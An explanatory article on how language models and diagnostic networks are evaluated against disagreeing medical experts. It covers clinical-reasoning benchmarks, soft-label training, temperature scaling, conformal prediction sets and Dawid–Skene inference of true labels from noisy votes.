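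OpenAI's o3 scored highest in the published version, at 67.8%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Language models usually score much higher on multiple-choice medical exams. Some models matched or beat students on several of the ten collections, but none matched senior residents or attending physicians. *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, a Gateway article based on an interview with McCoy, puts the models level with first- or second-year students and below senior ones.

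The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, which the researchers interpreted as overconfidence. The scoring in 2013 penalized the same pattern. A model could judge the direction of every finding correctly and still lose most of the credit by choosing stronger ratings than the panel. Some of the gap between models and doctors may therefore reflect how each uses a five-point scale.

A simple check would be to score a program that answers 0 every time. About 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant finding, so 0 should earn full or nearly full credit on those. If 0 earned an average of 0.4 on the rest, the program would score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%, the same as o1-preview. The 0.4 is a guess, but a score of 58% is hard to interpret without the real figure.

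Results from other tests add to the doubt about the scoring. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews a study by Brodeur and colleagues in which o1-preview matched or exceeded several hundred physicians at triage and at reasoning under uncertainty from written cases. Yet o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o on script concordance. The two kinds of test evidently measure different things, and script concordance, which is scored against a panel's votes, isn't obviously the better measure of reasoning.

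But the scale can't explain everything. McCoy told The Gateway that the models treated irrelevant findings as significant about 90% of the time, while clinicians recognized and ignored them. Answering +1 when a finding has no bearing on the diagnosis is a mistake about the patient, no matter how one uses the scale. The exception would be a finding that shifts the probability very slightly, which a doctor might round to "no change" and a model might not.

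Tests without a concordance key have found related problems. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models were poor at listing possible diagnoses when information was scarce. Jiang and colleagues describe the models' typical failure as settling on one diagnosis too early. They also cite a study of 1,200 clinical documents in which models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time, sometimes turning a "possible" finding into a definite one.

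### Newer models

Results for newer models are harder to compare with doctors' scores. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a set of medical benchmarks that included McCoy's 750 questions. It ranked the models by how often they beat one another across many tasks, which doesn't show whether any of them has caught up with senior clinicians.

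*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more informative test. Its 2026 version covers models from late 2025, which newer models have since superseded. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases based on real patients' records. At each step, the model gets a new finding, rates its effect on a possible diagnosis from −2 to +2 and ranks all the diagnoses still under consideration. Two physicians answered separately, and a third settled their disagreements to produce a single answer key.

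| | Agreement on the effect of findings (weighted kappa) | Correlation of final rankings | Times the model changed a diagnosis's likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.69 | 0.61 | 429 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 354 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 0.63 | 323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 418 |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 0.65 | 0.57 | 737 |
| Two physicians with each other | – | 0.77 | – |

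The last column suggests that not all models that reason at length before answering overreact to new findings. Claude 4.5 Thinking changed its assessment almost twice as often as ordinary Claude 4.5 and agreed less with the physicians about the final ranking. GPT-5.2 Thinking made slightly fewer changes than ordinary GPT-5.2 and did about equally well.

The models' final rankings were further from the physicians' consensus than the two physicians' rankings were from each other. If that consensus were arbitrary, the physicians should have had as much trouble agreeing with each other as the models had agreeing with them. The gap suggests that models and physicians weigh evidence differently, though physicians trained in similar hospitals may share blind spots as well as skill. When Mehandru and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a physician's reasoning at each step, its agreement on the effect of findings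 rose from 0.68 to 0.80. That could mean that the model had the medical knowledge but weighed it badly, or that the explanations revealed which diagnosis the physician favoured.

This benchmark avoids the flawed credits, but its key has only one answer per question, so it omits the spread of opinion. The two physicians had chosen the same number only 52.6% of the time, so on nearly half of the questions a model loses credit for an answer that one of them may have given. A fairer test of how well a model predicts the spread would have it assign a probability to each of the five answers, then use a proper scoring rule to score those probabilities against each physician's original response.

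## What changes when models are trained or recalibrated on soft labels?

A developer who has kept the experts' votes can train a model on them, or use them to recalibrate a model already trained on hard labels. Both approaches bring the model's probabilities closer to the distribution of expert votes. Training on votes can also teach a model which cases experts dispute, whereas the simplest kind of recalibration applies the same adjustment to every case.

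### Training on vote shares

A neural network learns by adjusting itself to reduce a penalty, usually log loss. With a soft label, the penalty is the average of the log losses for all the diagnoses, weighted by vote share:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_k v_k \log p_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the share of the panel that chose diagnosis $k$ and $p_k$ is the network's probability for it. Statisticians call this the cross-entropy between the votes and the probabilities. Suppose three of five dermatologists call a lesion melanoma and two call it a harmless mole.

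| Network's probability of melanoma | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

When 60% of experts choose a diagnosis, training on the vote share gives the lowest loss when the network also assigns that diagnosis a probability of 60%, whereas with the majority label the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%. Tao and colleagues explain the general case by splitting cross-entropy into two parts. One is the entropy of the votes, which the network can't change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the vote shares and is zero only when they match.

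A panel of five gives only a rough estimate of the expert distribution, but the errors tend to cancel across many cases. The loss is linear in the vote shares, so its average over many possible panels equals the loss against the expert distribution. If a network sees many similar lesions, each labeled by its own small panel, the single prediction that minimizes the loss across them is close to the expert distribution. This argument fails if the network is large enough to memorize each panel's vote.

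Majority labels don't average out in this way. If 70% of experts would call a lesion malignant, a network that perfectly fits the majority votes of nine-member panels will output 90%. It will still rank lesions in the right order, but its probabilities will be too extreme. Chen Cheng, Hilal Asi and John Duchi's *How Many Labelers Do You Have?* (2022) uses a simplified mathematical model of labelling to show that access to the individual labels can make a calibrated model easier to train. Estimates based on aggregated labels improve more slowly as data accumulates, but they depend less on having the right model of how people label.

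The best-known early test of soft labels, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson et al., 2019), used everyday photographs and introduced the CIFAR-10H labels. Networks trained on these labels did better on images from other sources, according to *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* (Wright and Augenstein, 2025).

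### Soft labels for prostate cancer

A more recent medical study suggests soft labels help most when experts disagree about fine distinctions. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how far its glands have lost their normal structure, from Gleason pattern 3 to the more aggressive pattern 5. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, 2025) trained networks to outline these patterns in images of 1,015 small tissue samples. Three pathologists marked the patterns they saw in each image and gave a reason for each marking, such as "poorly formed glands". The researchers grouped the reasons into nine explanations, each belonging to one Gleason pattern.

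All three pathologists agreed on the Gleason pattern for 61% of tissue pixels, but on the explanation for only 45%. For another 14%, they gave three different explanations, so those pixels had no majority label. The researchers had to exclude them when training networks on hard labels, but could use every pixel with soft labels.

The researchers trained some networks on the explanations and then checked whether the predicted explanations implied the right Gleason pattern. They scored the overlap between the predicted areas and the majority's areas, averaged over four categories (the three patterns and benign tissue), with 1 as a perfect score. Among networks trained with cross-entropy, those trained on soft labels scored 0.625 and those trained on majority labels scored 0.168. The second score is extremely low, since a network could get about 0.17 by putting all the tissue in a single category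 that covered half of it.

When the networks learned the Gleason patterns directly, soft and hard labels worked about equally well. Mittmann and colleagues attribute the difference to higher agreement on the patterns, which means a majority vote discards less, and to the rarity of some explanations. The study's design probably also raised agreement on the patterns, because the pathologists who gave the explanations could see which pattern earlier graders had assigned to each area, although they were free to disagree.

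These scores measure overlap with the majority, so they don't show whether the probabilities matched the pathologists' split. Mittmann and colleagues also measured the average distance between the probabilities and the split. They report that networks trained with an overlap-based loss came closer to the split than networks trained with cross-entropy on the same soft labels. This can happen even though cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities match the split, because that fact doesn't determine how close a network will get after training on about 700 images.

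The study also shows that a display can hide information gained from soft labels. One of the nine explanations is comedonecrosis, dead tissue inside a tumour's glands, which matters for judging a patient's risk. A second pathologist rarely confirmed it in the same place, so it was seldom the majority label. The network gave it some probability but never ranked it first, so a pathologist shown only the most likely explanation for each area would never see it.

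### Vote shares are not always the best soft labels

Wright and Augenstein tested soft labels on four non-medical tasks. They trained networks on crowd votes and tested them on data from a different source, or with labels from a different group of people. They compared majority labels with seven kinds of soft label. Some use the votes directly, some give more weight to labellers who usually agree with the majority, and others infer a hidden true answer. They also tried a simple average of all seven. The table gives the log loss (lower is better) on the test data, after they adjusted each network's temperature on part of that data.

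| Task | Majority labels | Vote shares | Average of seven soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.596 | 0.637 | 0.595 |
| Part of speech of each word | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.687 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 0.459 | 0.613 | 0.440 |
| Object in a photograph | 0.527 | 0.488 | 0.500 |

Plain vote shares clearly beat majority labels only for photographs, and did much worse for toxic comments. The average beat majority labels on all four tasks. On the first task, which had only 800 training examples, the margin was just 0.001, while results typically varied by 0.05 or more between training runs.

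Training on vote shares did poorly partly because each test case had only one correct answer. For toxic comments, that answer was the majority vote of a broader group than the one that supplied the training labels. A network that reproduced a 60 to 40 split would lose points on such a test for the same reason as the oracle that knew every vote. Wright and Augenstein also compared the networks' probabilities for toxic comments with the spread of votes in the broader group. The network trained on plain vote shares was among the closest to that spread, so its ranking depended on whether the target was the majority vote or the spread.

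### Recalibrating a finished model

Most hospitals buy models they can't retrain, but they may be able to adjust the models' probabilities. Tao and colleagues tested several ways to do this using a network's raw scores and a separate set of labelled cases.

The simplest method is soft-label temperature scaling, in which the developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy against the vote shares. A single temperature can correct much of the distortion from majority labels because they exaggerate differences between raw scores by a fairly constant factor. In a network that perfectly fits the majority votes of nine-member panels, the raw-score lead of "malignant" over "benign" is about 2.5 times too large for lesions on which experts split 55 to 45, 2.6 times at 70 to 30 and 3.2 times at 90 to 10. Dividing all the raw scores by a number in that range would undo most of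 the exaggeration.

A second method uses one randomly chosen vote per case instead of the vote share.

A third method, Dirichlet calibration, combines the scores, so the new score for melanoma can depend on the old scores for every diagnosis. This can correct specific confusions, for example if a network gives melanoma too little probability whenever its score for a mole is high. With ten diagnoses, Dirichlet calibration fits 110 numbers, compared with one for temperature scaling.

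The last method needs only majority labels. The developer calculates the network's average confidence in the majority label and uses the shortfall from 100% as an estimate of how much experts disagree. If the average is 80%, the method takes 20% of each hard label and spreads it evenly over all the diagnoses. With eight diagnoses, the majority label gets 82.5% and each of the others gets 2.5%. The developer then fits the temperature to these artificial soft labels.

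The table shows the ECE against labels drawn at random from the votes, for one network on each dataset.

| Recalibration method | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI | ISIC 2019 skin lesions (simulated votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97% | 27.79% | 25.87% |
| Temperature scaling, majority labels | 4.29% | 10.55% | 18.72% |
| Temperature scaling, artificial soft labels | 1.57% | 4.16% | 9.34% |
| Temperature scaling, one vote per case | 1.45% | 2.82% | 10.09% |
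| Temperature scaling, vote shares | 1.51% | 3.22% | 9.76% |
| Dirichlet calibration, vote shares | 1.25% | 2.57% | 8.35% |

Every method that replaced the majority labels reduced the calibration error substantially. The differences among those methods are less reliable, because the ECE of ordinary temperature scaling alone varied by about half a point when Tao and colleagues repeated the ChaosNLI test with different random splits of the data. On CIFAR-10H, recalibration needed only about 250 cases to bring the ECE below 2%.

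Tao and colleagues simulated the votes in the last column by drawing them from a confusion matrix, a table of how often readers give each diagnosis for each kind of lesion. In this matrix, a reader calls a melanoma "melanoma" 73% of the time and "mole" 14% of the time. Simulating votes this way favours Dirichlet calibration, which can learn this sort of pattern between diagnoses. The method might do less well with real readers, whose disagreement also depends on the individual image. Tao and colleagues name two chest X-ray collections, VinDr-CXR and CheXpert, that have separate readings from several radiologists and could provide a better test.

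The method that needs no votes works surprisingly well, but it never measures disagreement. Two hospitals with the same network, cases and majority labels would get the same temperature from it, even if doctors disagreed far more at one than at the other. On a second network for skin lesions, it produced a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 based on the simulated votes, and the ECE fell only from 17.04% to 15.49%. The risk is greatest for a network whose confidence is close to 100% on every case, because the method would then estimate that experts hardly ever disagree.

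In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) tested three sizes of network on CIFAR-10H and on each of the two halves of ChaosNLI. In all nine combinations, a temperature fitted to majority labels gave a worse Brier score against the vote shares than one fitted to the vote shares. The average difference was 0.003 for photographs (CIFAR-10H) and 0.079 for language (ChaosNLI).

The language figure is probably too high. Dogah fitted the soft-label temperature to half of the ChaosNLI questions and tested it on the rest, but fitted the majority-label temperature to a separate validation set. ChaosNLI consists of unusually contentious questions, so a temperature fitted to ordinary ones may be too low for it even when judged against majority labels. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures to ChaosNLI and found a difference of only about 0.02. The two studies agree closely on photographs.

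### Why one vote per case is enough

A single vote per case works as well as 51 or 100 because temperature scaling estimates one number from all the cases together, so the randomness of individual votes averages out. One vote gives almost no information about how experts would split on that case, but temperature scaling doesn't require the split for any one case.

In the earlier example of a network that gives every lesion a raw score of 2 for malignant and 0 for benign, the temperature that matches a 70% vote share is 2.36. With one random vote for each of 100 lesions, the share of "malignant" votes is typically between 65% and 75%, which gives temperatures from about 1.9 to 3.1. With 5,000 lesions, the share is typically between 69.4% and 70.6%, and the temperature is between about 2.3 and 2.4.

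Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10H. With one vote per image, it averaged 3.17 over five repetitions, compared with 3.18 when they used all the votes, and the ECE was 1.53% instead of 1.51%. The two methods' ECEs were within 0.6 points of each other for all eight combinations of network and dataset tested.

A hospital that can pay for 1,000 readings will usually estimate the temperature more precisely from 1,000 cases read once than from 200 cases read five times, because the larger set includes a greater variety of patients. But the hospital has to choose the reader of each case at random from the pool. If one cautious dermatologist reads all 1,000 cases, the temperature will reflect only her habits.

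Methods that fit more parameters need more information. To know which cases are controversial, a hospital needs several experts to read each one.

### What one temperature cannot do

Temperature scaling assigns the same confidence to a contested case and an uncontested one if the network gives both the same scores. For example, a network might output 98% melanoma for each of 200 lesions. All the experts agree with it on 100 of them, but only 60% agree with it on each of the others. The average agreement is 80%, so soft-label temperature scaling lowers the network's confidence to 80% for all 200.

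The ECE is now zero, although every probability is 20 points off. The network's probabilities for the contested lesions have improved, since they used to be 38 points too high, but its probabilities for the textbook melanomas have got worse.

Results on ChaosNLI suggest this happens in practice. Fitting the temperature to vote shares instead of majority labels cut the ECE by more than two-thirds. The Brier score, which also depends on how well a model tells cases apart, fell only from 0.537 to 0.520.

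A separate temperature for each case might help, but it would need some sign of which cases are disputed. Tao and colleagues predicted the temperature from the network's own scores, but this didn't improve on a single temperature in any of their eight tests. They argue that those scores reflect the network's uncertainty, which is only loosely related to how much people disagree. They fitted this method only to majority labels, so it might do better if fitted to votes. Even then, it couldn't separate the 200 lesions above, because their scores are identical. A network trained on soft labels could separate them if the contested lesions looked different from the others.

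### Sets of diagnoses

Soft labels can also help a developer choose the cutoff in conformal prediction, the lowest probability at which a diagnosis enters the set shown to the doctor. For example, a developer who has 99 labelled cases and wants the set to include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time lists the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis in each case and uses the tenth lowest as the cutoff. If that is 8%, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%. If a new patient resembles the labelled ones, the probability of their correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the cutoff.

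The guarantee covers only the kind of label the developer used, which is why the dermatology sets based on top-weighted diagnoses fell about 10 points short when judged against expert opinion as a whole. Stutz and colleagues' remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws labels at random from the experts' opinions. The strength of its guarantee depends on the number of labels drawn per case.

With one label drawn per case, the usual proof applies and the sets meet the target in full, but another random draw would give a somewhat different cutoff. Drawing ten labels per case makes the cutoff more stable, but the proof no longer applies because ten labels for one patient are not equivalent to ten separate patients. The best general result allows twice the chosen error rate. For a target of 73%, the allowed error rate rises from 27% to 54%, so the guarantee drops to 46%.

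In practice, the sets still reached 73%. Developers who need a stronger guarantee can use a version from Stutz and colleagues that sets aside some of the labelled cases to measure how the combined labels behave. This version guarantees nearly the full target but leaves fewer cases for choosing the cutoff.

*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) removes the doubling in another way, by replacing ranks with e-values. The older method ranks each possible diagnosis against the labelled cases, once for every set of drawn labels, and averages the ranks. The average can understate the error rate by up to a factor of two. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 for the correct answer, so the chance that it reaches 10, for example, is at most 10%. An average of e-values is still an e-value, so a developer can combine any number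 of labels per case without weakening the guarantee.

Their e-value compares the log loss for a possible diagnosis with the average log loss on the labelled cases. With a target of 70%, the method leaves out a diagnosis if its log loss is at least 3.3 times the average (1 divided by 0.3). If the average is 0.5, that excludes diagnoses with a probability below about 19%.

The improvement is mostly theoretical so far. In a test on 857 ambiguous CIFAR-10H images with a coverage target of 70%, the e-value sets contained the label about 90% of the time, so they were larger than necessary. The older method reached about 70% with smaller sets. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a developer could also guarantee 70% coverage with the older method by setting its target to 85%, and would then get nearly the same coverage as with e-values. They don't know why the older method does so much better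 than its guarantee.

All these guarantees hold on average across patients. For example, sets that cover 90% of expert opinion on easy cases and 56% on contested ones would meet a 73% target if both kinds were equally common. The guarantees also assume that new patients resemble the labelled ones, which may not be true when a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere.

### Errors that the experts share

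Soft labels preserve the experts' shared mistakes along with their disagreements. For example, a network that perfectly learned the dermatologists' votes in Cino and colleagues' study would rank the wrong diagnosis first for all 14 basal cell carcinomas among the difficult images.

This problem can be large. In Wright and Augenstein's part-of-speech training set, the crowd's most popular answer differed from the expert's for about 20% of the words. Weighting the labellers by skill or inferring a hidden true answer barely helped, since no method matched the expert on more than 80.1% of the words. On CIFAR-10H, by contrast, where people only had to recognize everyday objects, the most popular answer was right for 99.2% of the images.

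Recalibration has the same weakness. If most dermatologists are wrong about a kind of lesion, a model with a temperature fitted to their votes can be badly overconfident when measured against biopsy results.

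## Can the truth be inferred from the disagreeing labels?

Developers who have only experts' votes but want a model's probabilities to match patients' actual conditions can treat each vote as a noisy label, an error-prone report of one true diagnosis. If they know how often each expert errs and in which direction, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of disease from the votes.

Suppose three doctors read the same scan. One of them says "disease" for 90% of patients who have it (her sensitivity) and "no disease" for 90% of those who don't (her specificity). Her two colleagues each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%. On this scan, she says "disease" and both colleagues say "no disease".

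Her answer is nine times as likely if the patient is ill (0.9 / 0.1). Each colleague's answer is 0.57 times as likely if the patient is ill (0.4 / 0.7), which is only weak evidence of health. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are

$$9 \times 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 2.9 \text{ to } 1,$$

a probability of about 75%, so the minority wins. If only 5% of similar patients have the disease, the same three votes give a probability of 13%.

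### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Developers rarely know these error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate them from the votes alone, without knowing the correct diagnoses. The paper addressed errors in patient records, and its method has since become the standard way to infer unknown true labels from several labellers.

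Each reader has a confusion matrix, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis comes down to a sensitivity and a specificity. The method works in rounds:

1. Guess the true diagnosis of every patient, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each reader with the guesses to estimate her confusion matrix, and count how common each diagnosis is.
3. Use those estimates and Bayes' rule to work out a new probability of each diagnosis for every patient.
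4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

From the second round on, the guesses are probabilities, so a patient with a 75% chance of disease counts as three quarters of an ill patient and one quarter of a healthy one.

In this invented test, the three doctors above assess the same 2,000 patients, half of them ill. Each combination of votes occurs exactly as often as the doctors' error rates predict.

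| | Sensitivity and specificity judged by the majority vote | After the estimates settle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reader | 87% and 82% | 90% and 90% |
| Each weak reader | 74% and 80% | 60% and 70% |

The majority vote makes the weak readers look more accurate than they are because they supply two of its three votes. Over successive rounds, the method raises its estimate of the strong reader's accuracy because her answers fit the overall pattern of votes better. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". For the 193 patients whom only she calls ill, the estimated chance of disease starts at 30% in the first round, first exceeds 50% in the eighth, and settles at 75%. Of those 193 patients, 144 (75%) are ill.

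Over all 2,000 patients, the majority vote is right 83% of the time and the method's most probable diagnosis is right 90% of the time. The gain is this large because the readers differ so much in accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve labellers, two of them wrong more often than right. When labellers also missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, the Dawid–Skene method recovered 88.1% of the true answers from three labels per item, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. In a version with neither the two bad labellers nor the lopsided errors, the method's lead was only 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

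Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method may hardly differ when the doctors are competent. In *Concordance in Basal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis* (Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues, 2024), four dermatologists marked which of seven visual features, such as ulceration, they saw in each of 204 skin lesions. The two methods produced the same list of features for 200 of the lesions, while pairs of dermatologists agreed on an average of only 128. The 200 lists may still be wrong, and a biopsy can't show whether a photograph contains a given feature.

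### Modelling each doctor inside the network

A neural network can also learn each doctor's grading habits while it learns to read the images. In *Who Said What* (2018), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues tried this on diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it on a five-point scale from photographs of the retina. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor grading the same image twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time.

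The network had one shared part for analysing the image and 31 outputs. Thirty outputs learned to predict the grades of one ophthalmologist each, and the last predicted the grades of all the doctors who had graded fewer than 1,000 images. For a new image, the network predicted the grade each doctor would give and averaged the predictions. Guan and colleagues then let it learn a weight for each doctor, so that some doctors' predicted grades counted for more. They tested it on 3,547 images that three retina specialists had graded, discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

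| Training method | Wrong grade on the test images |
|---|---|
| Predict the average opinion | 23.83% |
| Predict each doctor, then take a plain average | 21.86% |
| Predict each doctor, then take a weighted average | 20.58% |

Training the ordinary network on labels from a successor of the Dawid–Skene method lowered its error by only 0.09 points. So knowing which doctor gave which grade helped mainly when the network itself could use that information. The network learns how much weight to give each doctor by using its models of some doctors to predict the grades that other doctors gave, not by comparing anyone's grades with the truth. A doctor therefore doesn't get less weight for mistakes that her colleagues also make.

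Guan and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, and label noise can affect the two very differently. In a side experiment with handwritten digits, they changed half of the training labels at random to a wrong digit. The network's error rate on clean test images rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%, because the correct digit was still by far the most common label for images of that digit. But a network whose confidence exactly matched the frequencies of those labels would be about 50% confident in answers that are right almost 98% of the time.

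### Correcting a calibration test for label noise

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 95% risk of disease, and 95 of them have it. One doctor labels all the patients, and she is wrong 10% of the time both for patients who are ill and for those who are not. She will call about 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86% of them ill, so the model will look 9 points overconfident.

If all doctors have this 10% error rate and err independently, the expert distribution averages 86% for these patients. A model that outputs 86% has the opposite problem, because it looks underconfident against majority labels.

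| Answer key | Share labelled ill | Model that says 95% (the true risk) | Model that says 86% (the share of experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor per patient | 86% | 9 points overconfident | Calibrated |
| Majority of three | 92.5% | 2.5 points overconfident | 6.5 points underconfident |
| Majority of a very large panel | 95% | Calibrated | 9 points underconfident |

If the error rates are known, the distortion is easy to undo by running the earlier formula for noisy labels backwards. If the labeller says "ill" for a share $a$ of healthy patients, a share $b$ of ill patients and a share $s$ of some group, the share of the group that is truly ill is

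$$m = \frac{s - a}{b - a}.$$

In the example, (0.86 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.95. Hanada and Futami apply the same correction to each label before computing the ECE, so "ill" counts as 1.125 instead of 1, and "healthy" as −0.125 instead of 0. Neither value is a valid probability for a single patient, but their average is correct because 86 "ill" labels and 14 "healthy" labels add up to 95.

The correction is sensitive to the assumed error rates. A developer who assumed that the doctor was wrong 5% of the time would get a true share of 90% and still think the model overconfident. Assuming 15% would give 101%, which is impossible. Poor readers also make the result less precise, because the formula divides by $b - a$. This multiplies the chance error in $s$ by 1.25 for the strong reader above, and by more than 3 for a weak reader for whom $b - a$ is only 0.3.

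A version for several diagnoses comes from Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $k - 1$ diagnoses. A model with true accuracy $A$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$(1-\varepsilon)A + \frac{\varepsilon}{k-1}(1-A).$$

The second term covers the cases where the model and the label give the same wrong diagnosis. With seven diagnoses and 20% noise, a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 72% of the time. Solving for $A$ in each bin gives a corrected calibration error. Penso points out that this is much easier than cleaning a dataset, because it requires only the average accuracy in each bin, not knowledge of which labels are wrong.

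Penso tested the method by corrupting 20% of the labels in three collections of medical images and using the resulting labels to choose a temperature. The table gives the calibration error on clean test labels for one type of network, using bins with equal numbers of cases.

| Images | No recalibration | Temperature from noisy labels | Temperature from noisy labels, corrected | Temperature from clean labels |
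|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6% | 11.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Skin lesions | 3.5% | 18.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Colon tissue | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

In all three collections, ordinary temperature scaling on noisy labels left the network worse calibrated than no scaling. The noise made the network look overconfident, so the fitted temperature was too high, whereas majority labels tend to make it too low. The correction removed most of the calibration error caused by the noise, but the conditions were ideal because Penso had added the noise himself and gave the method the exact error rate.

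### How many readers are enough?

Penso also tried to estimate the noise from the data, using an extra layer that learns during training how true labels turn into noisy ones. This worked fairly well when the diagnoses were about equally common, but failed on the full set of chest X-rays, where more than 60% of the images showed no disease. With 5% noise, the method using estimated error rates had a calibration error of 12.8%, compared with 5.9% for ordinary temperature scaling on the same noisy labels. With the true error rates, it would have been 4.3%. This is a serious limitation because few clinics see every diagnosis equally often.

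One label per patient isn't enough to separate the labeller's errors from the model's. Hanada and Futami show this with a model whose risk estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A doctor labels 35% of patients ill where the model's estimates are lowest, and the share rises steadily to 65% where they are highest. The middle two rows of this table give Hanada and Futami's two explanations, which fit her labels equally well. Their formula also allows the explanations in the other two rows.

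| Healthy patients she calls ill | Ill patients she calls ill | True risk, from the model's lowest score to its highest | Model's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 35% to 65% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 31% to 69% | 15.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% to 75% | 12.5% |
| 35% | 65% | 0% to 100% | 0% |

Either the doctor is perfect and the model is badly miscalibrated, or the model is perfect and the doctor is poor. We could not tell which by adding more patients, however many we added.

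A second doctor's labels help, but they aren't enough to determine how accurate each doctor is. Suppose half of the patients are ill, each of two doctors calls half of them ill, and the doctors agree on 62%. These votes could come from doctors who are right 80% and 70% of the time, or from doctors who are right 90% and 65% of the time.

Counting the unknowns explains why. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, each reader has two error rates, and the share of patients who are ill is one more unknown. Two readers therefore leave five unknowns, but their votes can form only four patterns, whose frequencies supply three independent facts, because they must add up to 100%. Three readers leave seven unknowns and supply seven facts. If each of them does better than chance and their errors are independent, there is only one solution. (Without the assumption that they beat chance there would be a second, in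 which "ill" and "healthy" trade places and every reader is nearly always wrong.)

Two readers are enough if the patients come from two groups with different rates of disease and each reader's error rates are the same in both groups. Hui and Walter showed this in 1980, and Hanada and Futami apply it by grouping patients according to whether the model gives them high or low scores. The scores needn't be calibrated, but they must sort patients well enough that the two groups have different rates of disease.

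Hui and Walter were studying diagnostic tests, for which statisticians call the same approach latent class analysis. The "latent class" is the patient's hidden true condition, and a blood test, a scan and a physical examination can take the place of the readers. Such methods are often needed. In a review of them, Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined gold standard. They also warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right. If a senior and a junior doctor are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of patients. Treating the senior doctor as infallible would make the junior's error rate appear to be 18% instead of 10%.

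Three readers give just enough information to estimate the error rates, but not enough to test the assumptions as well. The solution will usually fit the votes perfectly whether or not the readers' errors are independent. Four readers supply 15 facts for 9 unknowns, so a bad fit can reveal that at least one assumption is wrong.

### Readers who make the same mistakes

As with simple vote counting, the assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the method.

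Suppose a strong reader is right 90% of the time. Her two colleagues, who trained together and always give the same answer, are right 70% of the time. All three read the same 1,000 scans, half of them from ill patients. They agree on 660, and the colleagues outvote the strong reader on the other 340.

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that two readers who never disagree are both right. It estimates that the colleagues are right 100% of the time and the strong reader 66% of the time, and these figures reproduce every vote count exactly. It gives the colleagues' diagnosis a probability of 100% on each of the 340 disputed scans, although the strong reader is right on 270 of them. Running the method for longer or adding more scans would only give the same wrong answer more precisely. A developer who used these error rates to correct a calibration test would shift it toward the colleagues' mistakes.

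Real readers' errors overlap less than this, and they distort the estimates less. In one simulation in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994), three observers assessed patients for a disease with a true prevalence of 5%. The errors of the two more accurate observers were correlated at half the maximum possible strength, and the average estimate of prevalence rose to 7%.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that shared errors can mislead even someone who knows every individual error rate. They study panels of language models that grade other models' answers, which often share training data and therefore blind spots. In one example with three judges, a calculation that uses each judge's correct error rate but assumes the judges err independently gives the wrong label a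 probability close to 1. They also prove that even when every judge is better than chance, such a calculation can still get a fixed share of cases wrong however large the panel grows, because it treats a shared error as overwhelming evidence.

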